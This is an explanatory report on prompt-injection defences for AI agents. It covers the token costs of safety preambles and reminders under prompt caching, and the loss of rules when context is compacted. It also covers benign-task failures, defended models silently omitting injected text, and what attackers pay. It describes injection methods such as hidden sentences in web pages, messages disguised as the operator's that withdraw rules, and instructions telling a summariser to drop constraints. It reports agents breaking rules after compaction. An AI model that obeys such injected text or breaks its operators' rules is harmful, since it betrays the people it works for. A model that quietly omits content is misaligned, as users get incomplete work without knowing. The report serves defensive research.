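Suppose an agent makes 50 model calls. This number is realistic, since *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical session at 30 to 50 or more tool calls. The developer has written a 1,000-token safety preamble and a 50-token reminder that the program adds after each of the 49 tool results. The tenth result is a web page in which an attacker has hidden one 20-token sentence.

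The model reads the preamble 50 times. It reads the first reminder 49 times, the next one 48 times, and the last one once. For n calls, a preamble of P tokens and a reminder of r tokens, the total is

nP + r × n(n − 1)/2

Over 50 calls, the model reads 50,000 tokens of preamble and 61,250 tokens of reminders. It reads the attacker's sentence in the 40 calls after it arrives, for a total of 800 tokens. Doubling the number of calls would double the preamble tokens read but roughly quadruple the reminder tokens, because there would be twice as many reminders and the model would read each one about twice as often.

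Prompt caching makes most of this reading cheap. The provider saves the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists three prices per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2: $8 without caching, $10 to process text and store it for five minutes, and $0.20 to read it from the cache. In the example, each token is charged at the $10 rate once and at the $0.20 rate after that. The table covers only the preamble and the reminders.

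| Model calls | Preamble tokens read | Reminder tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 61,250 | $0.89 | $0.06 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 247,500 | $2.78 | $0.13 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 995,000 | $9.56 | $0.35 |

The cost of the reminders stays small because the part that grows with the square of the number of calls is almost all cached reading, which is billed at a fortieth of the normal price. Rereading a reminder fifty times costs as much as processing it the first time. Across a whole run, rereading the reminders costs as much as adding them only after about 100 calls.

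The attacker's sentence costs the operator 0.6 cents without caching and 0.04 cents with it.

The rest of the context costs far more than the defensive text. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates an average web page at 2,500 tokens. If every tool result were a page of that length, the 49 pages would cost $24.50 without caching and $1.81 with it, 50 times as much as the reminders. These figures exclude the model's own output and the rest of the system prompt.

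### When the discount doesn't arrive

Lumer and colleagues tested caching on four models in more than 500 sessions with 10,000-token system prompts. With the best caching strategy for each model, total costs fell by 41% to 80%. The saving in the example is higher, at about 93%, partly because the example leaves out output costs and partly because Fable 5.2 has an unusually large discount on cached reads. For most Claude models, cached reads cost a tenth of the input price.

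Caching also fails easily, because a change anywhere in the prompt forces the provider to reprocess everything after it. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 108 cases, the software produced no error. In one of these, the program reassembled its system prompt on every turn, which raised costs by about 75%. Another 13 defects came from a value that changed with each request, such as a timestamp, in the part of the prompt that was supposed to stay the same.

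A program that generates a new spotlighting marker for every call and names it in the system prompt changes the start of the prompt each time, so it loses the prompt-caching discount. It can keep the discount by leaving earlier documents as they are and announcing each new marker alongside the document that uses it. An attacker who had seen an old marker still couldn't use it in a new document.

Deleting old reminders can raise the cost in a similar way. Keeping only the latest one stops the total amount of reminder text the model reads from growing with the square of n. But Anthropic's cache stores a prompt only up to a point that the developer marks, and its automatic setting puts that point at the end. If the stored text ends with a reminder that the program then deletes, the next request no longer matches the stored text. With no other stored point to fall back on, the example run, including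 its web pages, would cost about $31 instead of $1.87. Developers can avoid this by marking the point just before the reminder.

The calculation also assumes that each call comes within five minutes of the previous one. After a longer gap, the provider has to process the whole context again, unless the developer has paid more to store it for an hour.

### Rules that disappear when an agent summarises its history

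Long runs eventually fill the context window. Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *Compaction* recommends an automatic version for long conversations and agent work. Compaction also limits how many reminder tokens the model reads, because it removes old reminders along with the rest of the history. If the program compacted the context every 50 calls, the model would read about a quarter as many reminder tokens over a run of 200 calls as it would without compaction.

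But the summary may leave out a rule that the agent still needs. Chen (2026) tested this with nine tasks in *Governance Decay*. In each, the agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It then worked through a long series of harmless steps before receiving a request that would break the rule. A program, rather than a model, checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen ran each task three times per model under each condition, for 1,323 runs in total. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke the rule.

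| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | After compaction | Compaction with an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 | 28 |

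Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never giving it, because DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never seen it. This evidence is weak because each figure comes from only 27 runs. The rise in violations from 0% to 30% across all seven models is much better supported.

The violations came from the missing rule, not from dilution. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was still visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without the rule, and the rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time after reading its own summaries and 53% of the time after reading DeepSeek's.

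Compaction mostly affected rules that a model wouldn't follow without being told. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules that safety training already covers, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A developer who tested only the second kind of rule could miss most of the problem.

The effect is larger when the program compresses more. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Few developers would want a 15-word summary of a long job, so the main results probably overstate the effect of a single, longer summary. But repeated compaction makes the problem worse. In another test, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. The problem also appeared in existing software. With LangMem's summariser, DeepSeek broke the rules in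 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

Compaction won't remove a preamble from the system prompt if the program preserves system messages. In Chen's test, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a preserved system message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction and by 45 when it came from the agent's memory. Claude Code keeps its system prompt and reloads project instructions from disk, and the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework preserves system and input messages when it summarises. These protections don't cover a rule that a user types halfway through a session. Developers also can't always check the summary, because OpenAI returns an encrypted item that people aren't meant to read.

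Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps the rules in a separate store and inserts them word for word after each compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models, with and without the injection in the table. The rules were about 47 tokens, which would cost a twentieth of a cent to add at Fable 5.2's price. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the context. Keeping the oldest turn of the conversation also prevented violations. A prompt in the style of spotlighting didn't help, because marking outside text as untrusted can't restore a deleted rule.

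Pinning failed in 17% of runs when a recent message was disguised as the operator's and withdrew the rule. Stating that only the operator could change pinned rules lowered the failure rate to 10%. The model still had to decide from the text alone who had written the message.

A reminder after each tool result gives some of the same protection if it includes the rule, rather than only the user's task as prompt sandwiching does.

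### Harmless tasks that fail

Defensive text can also stop an agent from finishing its work. *RAISED* measured this on five attack-free benchmarks of ordinary tool use and on AgentDojo's harmless tasks. The table gives scores in percent for Gemma 4 12B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B.

| Benchmark | Gemma, no defence | Sandwiching | Spotlighting | Nemotron, no defence | Sandwiching | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
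| AgentDojo | 84.5 | 83.5 | 80.4 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 47.4 |
| BFCL | 57.0 | 33.0 | 57.5 | 30.0 | 19.0 | 33.0 |
| WorkBench | 55.9 | 54.9 | 50.4 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| ToolTalk | 65.4 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 | 47.4 | 43.6 |
| AsyncTool | 52.7 | 52.7 | 46.6 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| MMT-Bench | 53.0 | 49.2 | 53.4 | 43.7 | 34.9 | 43.1 |

Sandwiching did the most damage on BFCL, which tests tool use over several turns. The model may treat a repeated request as an instruction to start again. A developer who tested only on AgentDojo would have seen Gemma lose one point and concluded that the defence did almost no harm. The defence also helped little there, lowering attack success from 39.5% to 34.1%.

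These losses can exceed the cost of the defensive tokens. In the cached example, input for the whole run costs $1.87, about 33 times as much as the defensive text. If that text made one more run in 33 fail, the wasted input would double the cost of the defence, not counting the value of the unfinished work. Both models are fairly small, though, and larger ones may lose less.

### Text that a defended model leaves out

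An agent can finish its task and still get it wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants product reviews translated into Spanish. One review contains a sentence telling the reader to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. The model can obey the sentence, translate it or leave it out. The attack success rate is the same for the last two outcomes, although leaving the sentence out makes the translation incomplete. The user may not notice the omission, because the rest still reads fluently.

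Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 tests in which a model's output shows whether it followed an injection, treated it as data or ignored it. In one test, the model has to list the universities named in a document that contains an injected question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the injection, one that adds Stanford to the list has treated it as data, and one that does neither has ignored it. Security is the share of tests in which the model doesn't follow the injection, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't ignore it.

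None of the 48 combinations of model, settings and defence scored highly on both security and fidelity. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity without an added defence, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 63.4% security and 90.4% fidelity. The table shows how four defences affected Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. The rows don't add up to 100 because a model can answer the question and also treat it as data, and some output fits none of the categories.

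| Defence | Followed | Ignored | Treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 |
| ISE | 14.0 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| ASIDE | 5.7 | 24.7 | 39.6 |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9 | 53.7 | 37.7 |
| SecAlign | 0.7 | 26.1 | 67.0 |

ISE and ASIDE change how the model represents instructions and data, and SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction. DefensiveTokens is the closest of these to a preamble, but it uses learned vectors instead of written text, so the results are only indirect evidence about written warnings.

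DefensiveTokens and SecAlign look almost equally secure, but DefensiveTokens ignored the injected text more often. In the 574 tests where the undefended model had followed the injection, SecAlign treated the text as data in 54% and ignored it in 37%. DefensiveTokens treated it as data in 27% and ignored it in 60%.

The fidelity score makes SecAlign look worse than it is. The score fell from 92.3% for the undefended model to 73.9% with SecAlign, but the undefended model's score includes many answers in which it followed the injection. SecAlign handled the inserted text correctly more often than the undefended model did, whereas DefensiveTokens did so less often, so only the DefensiveTokens drop in fidelity reflects worse handling of that text.

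Agents showed the same problem when tested on 252 scenarios with injected text in tool results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash never followed the injection, but their fidelity was only 53%, 67% and 73%, respectively. SecAlign raised the security of Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 98% but lowered its fidelity from 44% to 32%.

The researchers planted all the text they scored, and much of it included typical attack phrases. A model may ignore such text more readily than a genuine instruction in a manual or an email, so these rates don't show how much a defence would omit from ordinary documents.

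Further training recovered some of the lost text. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer treating a suspicious passage as data, with ignoring it as the second choice and following it as the last. On editing tasks, which they had left out of the training, the share of passages the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still followed fewer than 1%.

If a system can only keep a suspicious passage or drop it, the right choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let α be the probability that the passage is unsafe. Hermon and colleagues show that dropping it is better when

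α > cost of lost text / (cost of lost text + cost of a successful attack)

If a successful attack does 99 times as much harm as dropping a safe sentence, the system should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. If the two do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. A translation service and an agent that makes payments should therefore treat the same sentence differently.

### What the attacker pays

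The attacker also pays for text, but mostly before the agent's run begins. The cost for each victim is

(writing + testing) / number of victims + placing the text in front of one victim

An attacker can write a 20-token sentence for almost nothing, but testing it on a private copy of the agent means paying for model calls, just as the operator does. Those calls include the preamble and reminders, so defensive text makes each test slightly more expensive. The attacker can save money by starting each test at the call where the agent reads the injection, instead of repeating the earlier steps.

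Automated searches for a short attack have taken from about a dozen queries to hundreds of thousands. Chen tried only six ways of telling the summariser to drop a rule. The most effective one for each model led to violations in 100% of runs on DeepSeek, 85% on GLM-5.1 and 65% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of that effect came from the long document around the instruction, since the document alone produced rates of 85%, 40% and 40%. Deleting a rule does no harm until someone asks for the forbidden action, and Chen's test included that request.

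Reusing an injection reduces the attacker's effort per victim only if the text also works on the other victims' models. Injections that Chen had chosen for either DeepSeek or GLM-5.1 succeeded at least 75% of the time on the other model, but only 10% to 20% of the time on Claude. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses may have to test the injection on several.

The developer's cost, by contrast, rises with every run. Over a million runs of 50 calls, the preamble and reminders in the example would cost about $56,000 with caching and $890,000 without. But that text is meant to protect against every attacker, so comparing its cost with that of a single injection would be misleading.

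There is much less evidence on the cost of placing an injection. Chen and Hermon and colleagues put their text directly into the model's context, so their results can't show how hard it is to get a page into an agent's search results or an email past a spam filter. *SecPO*'s cost per successful attack covers only queries to one defended model. A full cost estimate would also have to account for the attacker's working time, the share of messages that agents read, the accounts lost to blocking, and how long the wording keeps working as developers update their models.
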